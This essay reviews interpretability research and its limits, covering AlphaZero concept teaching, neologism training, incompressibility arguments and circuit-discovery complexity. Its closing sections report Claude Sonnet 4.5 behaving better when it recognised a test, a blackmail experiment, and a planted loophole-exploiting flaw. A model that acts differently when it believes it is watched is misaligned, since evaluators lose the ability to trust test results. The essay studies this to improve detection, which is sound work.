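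I find another example from Kim's talk less convincing. For years, researchers explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In 2018, Kim and colleagues found that the maps looked virtually the same after the weights of a trained network were randomised. Later work showed that a pixel with a score of zero can still affect the answer. Kim blames these failures on the assumption that machines share our vocabulary. But Kim also shows that one can answer the same questions by making enough small changes to the input and observing the output, which requires no new vocabulary. So the maps may simply have been a bad method.

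#### Four rival views

Hewitt and colleagues reply to four opposing views. One is that the gap will close by itself as models improve, since models that could barely write a paragraph a few years ago now write poetry and code. They answer that the gap only appeared to narrow while machines were approaching human ability, and that superhuman machines will widen it because, by definition, people don't yet know how to do what such machines do. This doesn't quite follow, because a machine can get superhuman results without superhuman concepts. A chess program, for example, can beat people by applying familiar concepts to many more positions than they can examine.

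Another view is that existing words are enough, since a long description can always replace a new word. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, which makes their paper's title an overstatement, but they reply that long descriptions are cumbersome. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe one each time, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Boolos's short proof shows that this reply is stronger than it may sound, but the definitions in the proof use only ideas that logicians already had. Harder cases include concepts like "jeong", which people learn mainly from examples because no definition captures them.

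Others hope for a complete map of a network's features and circuits. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that anyone could make one for a large model, or understand it. Neuroscientists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the small worm *C. elegans* but still don't understand how that system works.

The last rival view is that abstraction is only a compromise, and that the ideal is an exact account of the mechanism that leaves as little unexplained as possible. Hewitt and colleagues ask whether such an account would stop at circuits, single units, the silicon chip or its atoms. Researchers also choose the parts of a mechanistic account without considering what people can learn. A good neologism, by contrast, should name something just beyond what a person currently understands, which they could learn with help.

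### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess is good for testing whether people can learn a machine's concepts because there is a clear winner, ratings show who the best players are, and test positions can show whether someone has learned anything. Kim points out that in medicine, by contrast, even good doctors disagree. Lisa Schut, a former professional chess player, worked with Kim and others on such an experiment, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

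They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task, and required it to be minimal and teachable. They assumed that in chess a concept gives rise to a plan, a deliberate sequence of moves. AlphaZero makes its plans with a neural network and a search that explores possible continuations. The researchers looked for concepts in four stages.

1. **Extraction.** In a given position, the search follows one line of play and rejects others. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ those at the same step of a rejected line. The researchers looked for a direction v, with few non-zero entries, for which

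   v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ

   at every step, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. For example, if the activations are (2, 1, 0) on the chosen line and (1, 1, 3) on the rejected one, v = (1, 0, 0) gives 2 and 1. Such a direction stands for something that is more strongly present when AlphaZero follows its plan.

2. **Teachability.** They picked positions from AlphaZero's own games that matched the direction closely, and trained a second network to imitate AlphaZero's choice of moves in them. Then they tested this student on positions it had not seen. If it didn't play more like its teacher, they dropped the concept. This eliminated 96 per cent of the candidates.

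3. **Novelty.** They used only positions in which the final AlphaZero disagreed with an earlier version that was already superhuman. They also extracted a set of basic patterns from human games and another from the same number of AlphaZero games. A concept counted as new if the second set reproduced it more accurately.

4. **Inspection.** Schut went through the remaining concepts by hand to remove silly ones.

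Four grandmasters took part next, each of whom had won a world championship in classical, blitz or women's chess. They first chose moves in a set of positions. They then saw what AlphaZero would have played, without any explanation in words. Finally, they chose moves in new positions that involved the same concepts.

In one example from the opening, a grandmaster made a sensible developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero moved the bishop to a different square and went on to give up its queen, usually counted as nine points, for a bishop and a knight, which together count as six. People sacrifice a queen when they can see an immediate gain, such as checkmate, but AlphaZero did it to gain a lasting advantage in position and provoke weaknesses in the opponent's position. The grandmasters found the idea clever and could make sense of it in hindsight.

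According to *Alignment and Interpretability*, the players did better in the last phase than in the first, some significantly. They did not learn every concept perfectly, including some concepts that none of them learned. Kim considers the improvement remarkable, because coaches can spend weeks, months or even years teaching players of this strength one new thing.

Four players are enough to show that a person can learn something from AlphaZero's moves, but not to estimate how much people learn in general, because one player's good day can change the average considerably. As Kim describes the experiment, no comparison group solved both sets of positions without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The players might also have learned something vaguer than the intended concepts, such as that AlphaZero is unusually willing to give up material. A better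 test would include positions where giving up material is a mistake.

The participants also had the enormous stock of chunks that a chess master acquires over years, and an amateur might learn nothing from the same moves. The filters selected concepts that a student could learn, so the study provides little evidence about the other 96 per cent. Some of those may have been too alien to teach, but others may just have been meaningless directions that happened to satisfy the inequality.

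Even with these limits, the study is the best evidence here that people can learn a network's concepts when those concepts are new to them. It is weaker evidence that the grandmasters came to understand AlphaZero itself. They learned to choose some of its moves, which is a kind of prediction, but nobody tested whether they could predict the effects of changing its activations.

### Giving a language model a new word

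The grandmasters had no name for what they learned, but researchers working with language models have tried starting with the name. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) adds a new token to the vocabulary and trains only its embedding, leaving all the model's existing weights unchanged.

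For a word meaning "in one sentence", the training prompts are ordinary questions followed by "Give me a ~ answer", with the new word in place of the "~". Each prompt comes with a preferred answer of one sentence and a rejected answer of the usual length. Training adjusts only the new word's embedding, to make the preferred answer more probable, both in absolute terms and compared with the rejected one. The new word can therefore only bring out behaviour the model was already capable of.

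The researchers tried this on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, with 2,100 training examples for each of seven words. They then asked the model what each word meant, though its training had included examples of the word in use but no definitions. Its explanations were often apt. For a word trained to produce wrong answers, its explanation included "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

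A fluent description can still be false, so they tested each one by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word. They scored the result by

(behaviour with the description − usual behaviour) / (behaviour in the training examples − usual behaviour).

A score of 0 per cent means the description had no effect, and 100 per cent means it worked as well as the examples the word came from. For the fuller descriptions, a stronger model condensed Gemma's answers to twelve questions into one instruction. Gemma was also asked for one-word synonyms.

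| Trained behaviour | New word | Full description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The full descriptions did well on average, but a high score doesn't show that a description is accurate, because the test checks only behavioural faithfulness. For example, the description for wrong answers included instructions to reply with a random word or a random string of characters. Following those instructions will produce wrong answers whatever the new word means to the model, and the description scored higher than the word itself.

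#### Synonyms that only machines recognise

In an early experiment, Gemma unexpectedly listed "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closed about 65 per cent of the gap in length between its usual replies and the training examples. Asked for a lack answer about tiramisu, it gave the recipe as little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also reduced the median length of replies from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a much larger model, from 37 sentences to 4.

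Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they have the same effect on a model as the new word, though to people the two seem unrelated. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer made Gemma more flattering, and asking for a "tiny" one made it wrong more often. The effect depends on which odd word is in the prompt. "Statement" closed 86 per cent of the gap to one-sentence answers, while "record", which Gemma also suggested, closed none.

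In hindsight, "lack" makes some sense, since a short answer lacks things. But few people would have predicted the effect, which is a practical problem because someone who reads "lack" in a model's description of itself will take it in the human sense. The transfer to Gemini also shows that two networks can share a meaning for a word that people don't use. Both models come from Google, so they may share training data or methods, and the effect might not extend to other companies' models.

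#### How much the new words show

Nearly all the behaviours in these experiments already have names, such as "short" and "flattering". The experiments show that a model can learn a new label for a human concept, but neologisms are supposed to be needed for concepts that people lack. The closest thing to a machine concept was a word for answers that a Gemini model would rate as more probable than a reference answer. People have no word for this and can't judge it by reading. The new word produced such answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead. It also worked in combination with words for "short" and "containing numbers", though less reliably. This is progress in controlling a model, but nobody learned from it what makes Gemini rate an answer as more probable.

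For familiar concepts, ordinary language works about as well as new words. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained two new words for Mistral 7B, another open model. One meant answers of under 50 words, and the other meant answers suited to young schoolchildren. On the same kind of scale, the word for short answers scored 95.5 per cent and a plain instruction scored 94.8. For children's answers, the new word scored 69.2 and the plain instruction 85.7. When they used both new words together, the score for suitability to children fell to 23.4 per cent, so new words don't always combine as well as old ones.

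Park and colleagues trained only 4,096 numbers for each new word, compared with about 3.4 million when they used the usual alternative, retraining part of the model. The new words also did better, but the team had not looked for the best settings for retraining, and some of the retrained models repeated themselves endlessly.

When Park and colleagues asked Mistral to describe the word for children's answers, it sometimes made up words, including "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily". It defined "poornessily" as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. They suspect that these words were failed attempts at the new token, rather than names for the model's own concepts, because the model had never seen that token in an answer.

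### Could a model teach its own concepts?

Hewitt's team asked the model for a description and then tested the description themselves. A 2025 proposal, agentic interpretability, would have the model actively help its user understand it through dialogue. This could remedy a weakness of the chess experiment, in which the players saw AlphaZero's moves but could not ask about them. Unlike a fixed list of features, a language model could find out what a user already knows, choose a concept the user is ready to learn, and offer another example when the first one fails.

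A user can come away satisfied with a model's account of itself but mistaken about the model. The account may be wrong, or may use words like "lack" in a sense the user doesn't share, and a skilled teacher can make a wrong account more convincing. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of success. Saliency maps also looked informative, but when Kim and colleagues tested them with users, they did not help in practice.

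The chess experiment suggests a better measure. Users would predict what the model will do in a set of new cases, talk to it, and then make predictions about another set. A comparison group would spend the same time reading unexplained examples of the model's behaviour. If the group that talked to the model improved more, the dialogue would have taught them something the examples did not. Some of the new cases should involve interventions on the model's activations, since people could otherwise do well by learning its habits. Scoring would be easier than in most tests of teaching, because the researchers could check the predictions by running the model.

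## Are there systems that no human concepts could explain?

AlphaZero had some concepts that none of the four grandmasters learned. Better teaching might have helped, but several writers argue that no teaching will make some systems understandable to people. A usable explanation may not exist, may take too long to find, or may need concepts that no human mind can form.

### Facts that no rule can shorten

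Lillicrap and Kording argue that a capable network may have no short description:

1. A network that does as well as people in a complicated world must contain a great deal of information about that world.
2. Much of this information consists of particular facts that don't follow from any general principle.
3. People can understand a working description only if it is short.
4. So people can't understand a complete working description of such a network.

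To support the first premise, they cite estimates that people recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects and know more than a megabyte of information about their language.

Kolmogorov complexity makes the second premise precise. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines the Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f as the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f(x) for every input x. The choice of programming language changes K(f) by at most a constant, because a fixed program can translate one language into another. No procedure can calculate K(f) in general. A short program for f proves that K(f) is small, but failing to find one doesn't prove that K(f) is large.

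A counting argument shows that most collections of unrelated facts have no short program. Suppose a network has to answer a million yes-or-no questions. There are 2^1,000,000 possible lists of answers, but fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of k bits or fewer. With k = 999,990, fewer than one list in 500 can be produced by a program at least ten bits shorter than the list.

Rao's "complexity gap theorem" states that any explanation simpler than the original function must disagree with it on some input. If the two agreed everywhere, the explanation would give a program for the function shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible. The theorem doesn't show how often they disagree, or whether the disagreements matter. How it applies also depends on what one counts as the function. "Add the numbers and take the remainder" matches the answers of Nanda's modular addition network, but not the exact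 scores it gives to all 113 candidates, which most people would be content to leave unexplained.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related result that takes performance into account. Leaving out some small terms, it says

surprise + length of a complete explanation ≥ complexity of the answers.

The surprise is the average number of bits a person would need, given the model's probabilities, to pick out the right answer. The complexity is the average length of the shortest program that produces the right answer from the question. Anyone with a complete explanation can calculate the model's probabilities, so the explanation and those extra bits together make a program for the answer. The explanation's length plus the surprise therefore can't be less than the complexity. So a model that performs well in a complex environment can't have an explanation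 that is both short and completely faithful.

The inequality is less demanding than this conclusion suggests. One can always describe an answer by writing it out, so the right-hand side can't be much larger than the length of a typical answer. For a chatbot whose replies fill a page, the inequality only rules out complete explanations shorter than about a page. It demands more when applied to many questions at once. A model that correctly predicted all million yes-or-no answers with certainty would have zero surprise, so a complete explanation would need about a million bits. But those bits would record the facts themselves, with little information about how the model uses them.

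The best reply to the incompressibility argument depends on this difference. A telephone directory with a million entries has no short description, but a child can learn how to look up a number. Lillicrap and Kording similarly separate compact principles from incompressible data, although their principles are the network's architecture, training objective and learning rule. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) discusses the same approach and asks whether a description of vision would then have to include the whole training set. Knowing how a network learned also isn't enough to identify the procedures it ended up with.

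There is some evidence that language models have procedures that each apply to many facts. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, swapping one country for another could change the answers to several kinds of question at once. But many of their swaps failed, so models may not fully separate facts from procedures.

Go is a harder case for the reply. Lillicrap and Kording think that good play needs a very large number of rules, and that any small selection of them leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. These rules refine the procedure itself, so nobody can set them aside as mere data. It is an open question how much of a language model resembles a directory and how much resembles Go.

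### Weather, minds and terabytes

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue from the general character of complex systems in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025).

1. In a complex system, huge numbers of parts affect one another through weak, non-linear connections, and patterns emerge that a few parts alone would not show.
2. Scientists study such systems through their large-scale patterns. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron.
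3. Modern neural networks are complex systems, and their complexity makes them powerful.
4. So an attempt to explain them from neurons and circuits upwards will probably fail.

They also argue that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. They cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that were involved in one task. Those parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

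Potts (2025) replies in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that neural networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". They should therefore be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists don't seem discouraged from trying to understand.

The first part of this reply is weak, because nobody designed the trained weights. A closed, deterministic system can also be hard to summarize, as the cellular automaton rule 30 has been. The comparison with biology is more helpful, because biologists make progress by using cells and organs as units, and meteorologists use pressure systems and fronts in the same way. These are all intermediate abstractions, so the first two premises affect where people should look for abstractions but don't show that none exist.

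Hendrycks and Hiscott seem to accept this. They recommend representation engineering, which finds meaningful patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to control a model. Features are also patterns across many neurons, as is the workspace that Gurnee and colleagues describe, so the two sides disagree less than the article's title suggests. The argument from size leaves out explanations between a paragraph and a terabyte long, such as the thousands of pages medical students read to understand the human body.

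### Rules that nobody managed to write

An expert system is a program in which engineers write specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) uses the history of these systems in a proof by contradiction.

1. Suppose people could fully explain a large language model.
2. Then some set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input.
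3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. But expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the model does, and the supposition is false.

Cheng concludes that a model's valuable capabilities are exactly the ones people can't capture in rules. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, similarly said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

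The proof fails because steps 3 and 4 use "expert system" in different senses. Step 3 covers every readable set of rules that could exist, while the evidence for step 4 concerns the systems that people built, largely in the 1980s, by interviewing specialists. Cheng cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell", which explains well why the interviews failed. But a rule can exist even if the people who follow it can't state it. Few English speakers could give the rule that makes them say "big red balloon" and not "red big balloon", but linguists have worked it out by studying what speakers say. Likewise, few programmers would have thought of adding numbers with five cosine waves, but Nanda and colleagues found that method in a trained network.

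Cheng could answer that any set of rules as capable as a language model would be too large to count as readable. The argument then depends on what "readable" means, because the weights already amount to a list of exact instructions, each easy to read. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) argues that such a list is not, in general, an informative algorithm, because an algorithm should be a succinct and intelligible description. If full explanation requires succinct rules for every input, the argument is the same as the incompressibility argument. The history of expert systems adds only that people can't find the rules by asking specialists.

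The conclusion would be too strong even if the proof worked. If no complete set of rules exists, then at least one capability lacks rules, but the others may still have them. Cheng does accept that explanations of parts of a model have scientific and safety value.

Cheng also argues that rules should fail because language, logic and mathematical formulas consist of separate symbols, while the quantities in a network vary continuously, so a description in symbols must lose something. But a few symbols can describe a continuous shape exactly. The formula x² + y² = 1 describes every point of a circle, and researchers found circles in the networks that do modular addition.

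### Explanations that take too long to find

Even if a network has a small, understandable circuit for some behaviour, people might be unable to find it. A network with 300 neurons has 2^300 possible subsets of neurons, or about 2 × 10^90, which is too many to try. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a cleverer method could always avoid such a search. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks made of plain layers of neurons and form a large part of the transformers behind language models.

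In the table, a problem is "easy" if some method always solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. It is "hard" if such a method would also solve the NP-complete problems, a large family for which nobody has found a method that fast. Most computer scientists believe none exists.

| What the researcher wants to find | For given inputs | For every possible input |
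|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that produces the network's output by itself | Hard | Harder still |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
| A small set of neurons that shares at least one neuron with every circuit that works by itself | Hard | Hard |
| A circuit of any size that works by itself, and one neuron it can't do without | Easy | Unknown |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not to another | Easy | Unknown |

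The hard problems in the table remain hard for networks with few layers. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that five kinds of approximation fail, including finding a circuit close to the smallest possible size and getting the right answer with high probability.

The fourth problem shows how a less demanding goal can help. A researcher can start with the whole network and remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons left just before the change form a working circuit, and that circuit needs the neuron whose removal changed the output. With 300 neurons, this takes at most 300 runs. But the circuit may also contain many neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method, which also removes components one at a time, succeeds because it solves this easier problem. That would explain why the circuits it finds often contain unnecessary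 parts and fail on unfamiliar inputs.

This kind of hardness concerns the worst case. Unless most computer scientists are wrong, no fast method will find the smallest circuit in every possible network, so a company can't promise to find one in whatever network it trains next. But the networks that make the search slow may be contrived ones that training never produces. Satisfiability, the problem of whether a list of logical conditions can all hold together, is NP-complete, yet programs often solve large instances of it. Researchers can translate some of the hard problems for given inputs into satisfiability and use the same programs, though this doesn't work for finding a circuit that is correct on every input.

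Trained networks might also have helpful structure, such as many interchangeable circuits. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this, because existing methods give inconsistent results. Still, people seldom need the smallest circuit, and a few extra neurons may not make an explanation much harder to follow. The results also don't show whether people could understand a circuit once someone had found it.

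### Calculus for cats

In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022), the physicist Matthew Schwartz argues that the obstacle will be the human mind.

1. A mind's capacity limits what it can understand, so we shouldn't expect to teach calculus to a cat.
2. Machines will soon surpass our capacity, and the gap will keep growing.
3. So machines will have concepts that nobody could explain to us.

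Schwartz supports the second premise by comparing synapses, the connections between brain cells, with a model's parameters. A honeybee has about a billion synapses, a cat about 10 trillion and a person about 100 trillion. Google's language model PaLM had 540 billion parameters in 2022, and Schwartz estimated that such models were growing tenfold every year. At that rate, the largest models of 2026 would have more than 5,000 trillion parameters, but according to the University of Illinois lecture notes, the newest high-end models have about one trillion. These models can do calculus with a tenth as many parameters as a cat has synapses, so the count is a poor guide to which concepts a mind can have.

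Schwartz's example from particle physics is stronger evidence. Neural networks identify unstable particles, such as top quarks, from their decay products better than traditional methods do. Physicists can extract a few understandable quantities from such a network, but Schwartz says the network always does better than those quantities alone, and he expects the gap to grow. The extra accuracy could come from concepts people can't form, or from many small corrections that are each easy to understand, as in Go.

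The philosopher Colin McGinn called the general idea cognitive closure. A mind is closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can never produce the concepts needed to understand it. A cat's mind is presumably closed to arithmetic. McGinn thought that human minds might be closed to the link between the brain and consciousness, even though nothing about that link is supernatural. Since human brains evolved, it would be surprising if they could form every possible concept. But this doesn't show that a neural network uses any concepts that people can't form.

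The physicist David Deutsch holds that people can understand anything that has an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this idea to a fact about computers. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory, so a faster computer can't compute anything that a slower one couldn't eventually compute too. If explanation works the same way, people have a general ability that cats lack, and a machine could be quicker than people but would not have a further ability of that kind.

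The parallel doesn't prove Deutsch's claim. Given enough time, a person with a pencil could imitate a language model without understanding it. To understand it, people would need a concept that shortens the work, and nothing about general-purpose computers guarantees that such a concept exists. Neither McGinn's view nor Deutsch's is easy to test, because both are compatible with people having failed to understand something so far.

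### What burning logs have in common

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a more limited optimism in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book on the dangers of superhuman AI.

1. If something happens repeatedly and in similar ways, there is usually a common cause to discover. Fire is like this, but last week's lottery numbers are not.
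2. Intelligence shows such regularity. Much the same genes gave people brains that could chip handaxes and, later, design nuclear reactors, with no special brain area for each task.
3. So intelligence has general principles that people could discover.

People know what fire is, why it starts and how to control it, even though no two logs burn exactly alike and people may never be able to predict which ember will float away first. An ancient philosopher who watched the sparks might have wrongly concluded that nobody would ever understand fire. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention people with amnesia who repeatedly tell the same joke in the same words, which suggests that some stable calculation in the brain produces it.

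They also point out that scientists have often been wrong to call something permanently mysterious. In 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin still thought life required a special "vital principle". This record is a good reason to be cautious about such claims, but it doesn't mean there are no limits. Mathematicians have proved, for example, that no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every input.

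The argument from regularity supports a science of intelligence more than it supports an explanation of any particular network. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and allow that a language model such as ChatGPT may have no short, complete description, because it could produce similar behaviour for many unrelated reasons, with the relevant machinery in a thousand different places. They add that it might remain hard to understand even after decades of study. Their example of a fully understood system is Deep Blue, the hand-written chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue shows that a machine can surpass people at a task without using concepts they lack, but not that training will produce such a machine.

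General principles may not be enough to judge whether a particular model is safe. Firefighters can use the chemistry of combustion in any building, because fire always depends on heat, fuel and oxygen. But if two language models give similar answers for different internal reasons, people can't tell from general knowledge of intelligence which one will fail on an unusual request.

### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

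Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to state what interpretability researchers need to be true. They define alien concepts as concepts that affect a machine's behaviour but that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. The concepts that AlphaZero taught the grandmasters would not count as alien, because people could learn them with effort. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism has a weaker and a stronger version.

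- Strong: people can understand everything important for an intelligence's behaviour.
- Weak: people can understand most of its important behaviour.

Both versions apply only to intelligences that contain "implicit explanatory knowledge" and belong to a certain "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. Both versions also assume that people have plenty of time, good explanations, and tools such as external memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument that either version is true, and call for researchers to make the principle precise and then try to prove it.

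They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the weak version is true. They don't see how researchers could proceed if most of the concepts that matter in a model were alien, and they say researchers should consider changing direction if there is a convincing case against the weak version. They also worry that, if it is false, people might have to live in a world built on knowledge that only machines understand.

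The field as a whole may need the weak version, but many useful projects don't. Gurnee and colleagues' finding that recognising a test affected a model's decision about blackmail would still hold even if people couldn't understand most of the model's other concepts. A researcher who wants to show that nothing in a model would ever lead it to blackmail anyone needs something much closer to the strong version.

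A single important alien concept would refute the strong version. To identify one, researchers would have to find a pattern in the activations that reliably changes the model's behaviour when altered and that a second network can learn from examples, then show that people can't learn it even with long and careful teaching. The chess concepts that no grandmaster learned are possible candidates, but the grandmasters may have failed because their teaching was limited. A defender of the principle can always ask for more time and better tools, so the strong version is difficult to refute by experiment.

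The weak version is easier to test once researchers agree on what "most" and "important" mean. For example, they could choose a range of tasks in advance and measure how much of a model's behaviour, including its behaviour under interventions, people can predict with the best available explanations. If that share kept falling with each new generation of models, despite better methods and more effort, that would be evidence against the weak version. The theorems about incompressibility are not evidence against it, because they apply to complete descriptions, whereas the principle concerns only what is important.

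## What does an abstraction leave out, and when does that matter?

Every abstraction leaves something out, including any description of a large model that people can use. Engineers can still rely on an abstraction if they know which questions they can answer with it and when it stops working.

### Worn gears and leaking memory

Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, give a car's differential as an example of an abstraction with clear limits. A differential is a set of gears that lets the two driven wheels turn at different speeds, as they must in a bend, where the outer wheel has further to travel. The engine turns a casing that holds the gears, and the speeds obey

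left wheel + right wheel = 2 × casing.

The casing of a car's differential turns at the average speed of the two wheels, so if the casing makes ten turns a second and the inner wheel makes nine, the outer wheel makes eleven. If the casing is locked and a mechanic turns one wheel forwards, the other turns backwards at the same speed. A simulation of every atom would predict more than this equation, including how the gear teeth wear down, and the equation fails once they are worn enough to slip.

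Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it is easy to see when the gear model's predictions stop holding. The model assumes that the teeth interlock, and the teeth are part of the gears it describes, so a mechanic can open the casing and check whether the equation still applies.

Programmers treat computer memory as a long list of numbered cells. In this abstraction, each cell keeps the value last written to it, and reading one cell does not affect the others. In the usual kind of memory chip, each bit is a tiny electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it regularly. The cells sit in tightly packed rows, and each access to a row slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program reads one row often enough between refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can change even though no program wrote to it. Engineers call this effect Rowhammer, and attackers have used it to alter data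 that their programs had no permission to change.

The programmer's abstraction works only if no row of memory is read too often between refreshes. Nobody could discover this condition by thinking about numbered cells and their values, because it concerns physical distance and electric charge. Ordinary testing is also likely to miss it, because most programs seldom read memory in the harmful pattern, but an attacker who knows the pattern can produce it on purpose.

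Current explanations of language models are more like the memory abstraction than the gear model. An attribution graph can show that "Dallas" activates "Texas" on one prompt, but it doesn't show on which prompts this would stop happening. Researchers can measure how much a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct, but they can't learn from this what the missing part does.

Researchers often measure what an explanation leaves out by substituting it for part of the model and checking how much the model's predicted probabilities change. The result is hard to interpret. Bushnaq argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the same change probably means a much greater loss of internal structure in GPT-4 than in the older and smaller GPT-2. Destroying 95 per cent of GPT-4's circuits might still leave many of the most common predictions roughly right. The missing circuits would matter mainly in unusual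 cases, which are often the ones safety researchers care about. This is a thought experiment, since nobody can count GPT-4's circuits, but it is a good reason not to treat a small average error as proof that little is missing.

### Showing that something is there, and that nothing is

How much it matters that an abstraction leaves something out depends on the claim. "This mechanism contributes to that behaviour" is an existence claim. Researchers can support it by changing the mechanism and observing the behaviour, as they did when they replaced Texas with California. They may still be wrong about the mechanism, but finding other mechanisms in the same model wouldn't make a true claim false.

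A single undiscovered mechanism could refute the claim that nothing in the model would make it deceive its users. The evidence for that claim can therefore be no better than the evidence about the parts of the model nobody has explained.

A small calculation shows how much depends on those parts. Suppose researchers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model contains a harmful mechanism. They inspect 80 per cent of the model, with a method that would certainly recognise the mechanism there, and find nothing. If the mechanism was equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that it exists falls to

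(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2 per cent.

But the parts people can explain may be the simple ones, and a harmful mechanism may not be simple. If such a mechanism had only a 10 per cent chance of being in the inspected part, the same search would lower the probability that it exists from 10 per cent to about 9. To tell which figure is closer, researchers would need to know something about the part they haven't explained.

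The share that people have inspected is also much smaller than 80 per cent. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei reports that Anthropic, the company he heads, found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the 30 million would be at most 3 per cent of them.

Amodei thinks many worries about AI come from this inability to rule things out. Developers try to stop people from tricking models into giving dangerous information, but they can learn that a trick exists only by finding it. Some financial and safety-critical businesses avoid language models because nobody can fully limit what the models will do. He hopes for something like a brain scan that is highly likely to find many kinds of problem. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems"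 by 2027. A scan that finds most problems would be extremely useful, but it couldn't show that a model has none.

In an early exercise, one team at Anthropic gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to find out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. However, they knew there was a flaw and could stop once they had found it, whereas someone who finds nothing in a new model doesn't know whether to keep looking.

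A claim that a network lacks something is easier to support when the claim is narrower. For example, researchers can check that one known feature stays inactive on 10,000 chosen prompts. For some small networks, a compact proof can cover every possible input, but the guarantee gets weaker as the proof gets shorter.

### Subtracting the awareness of a test

Around the start of December 2025, researchers argued publicly about whether to keep aiming for full understanding. Neel Nanda, who had led the work on modular addition, now ran an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks and would work on partial understanding that it could test on practical tasks.

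Its main example was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. But Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. So the tests could not show how it would behave when it believed the situation was real.

Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes what Anthropic's researchers did about this:

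1. They took a pair of prompts, one telling the model that it was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user.
2. They subtracted the activations for the second prompt from those for the first. The difference is a direction that roughly represents being in a test.
3. They ran the alignment tests again and subtracted this direction from the model's activations as it worked.

The measured rate of misalignment rose from 0 to about 8 per cent. Nobody had a full account of how Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests or what it does with that information. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which did no better than the direction from a single pair of prompts.

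The result suggests that something along this direction was helping to keep the model's measured misbehaviour at zero. It also shows that the original 0 per cent was not good evidence that the model had no tendency to misbehave. In the blackmail experiment, the model behaved worse after researchers removed the directions for "fake" and "fictional", which supports the same interpretation.

The figure of 8 per cent is harder to interpret. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the rate without any awareness could be higher. It could also be lower, because changing a model's activations can damage its judgement in other ways. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty in this kind of work. Subtracting random directions of the same size would help check for them, since a similar rise in misbehaviour would suggest general damage.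 The 8 per cent is also a rate on Anthropic's tests, not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. A developer could fairly report that its tests had understated the problem, but could not claim to have found all of it.

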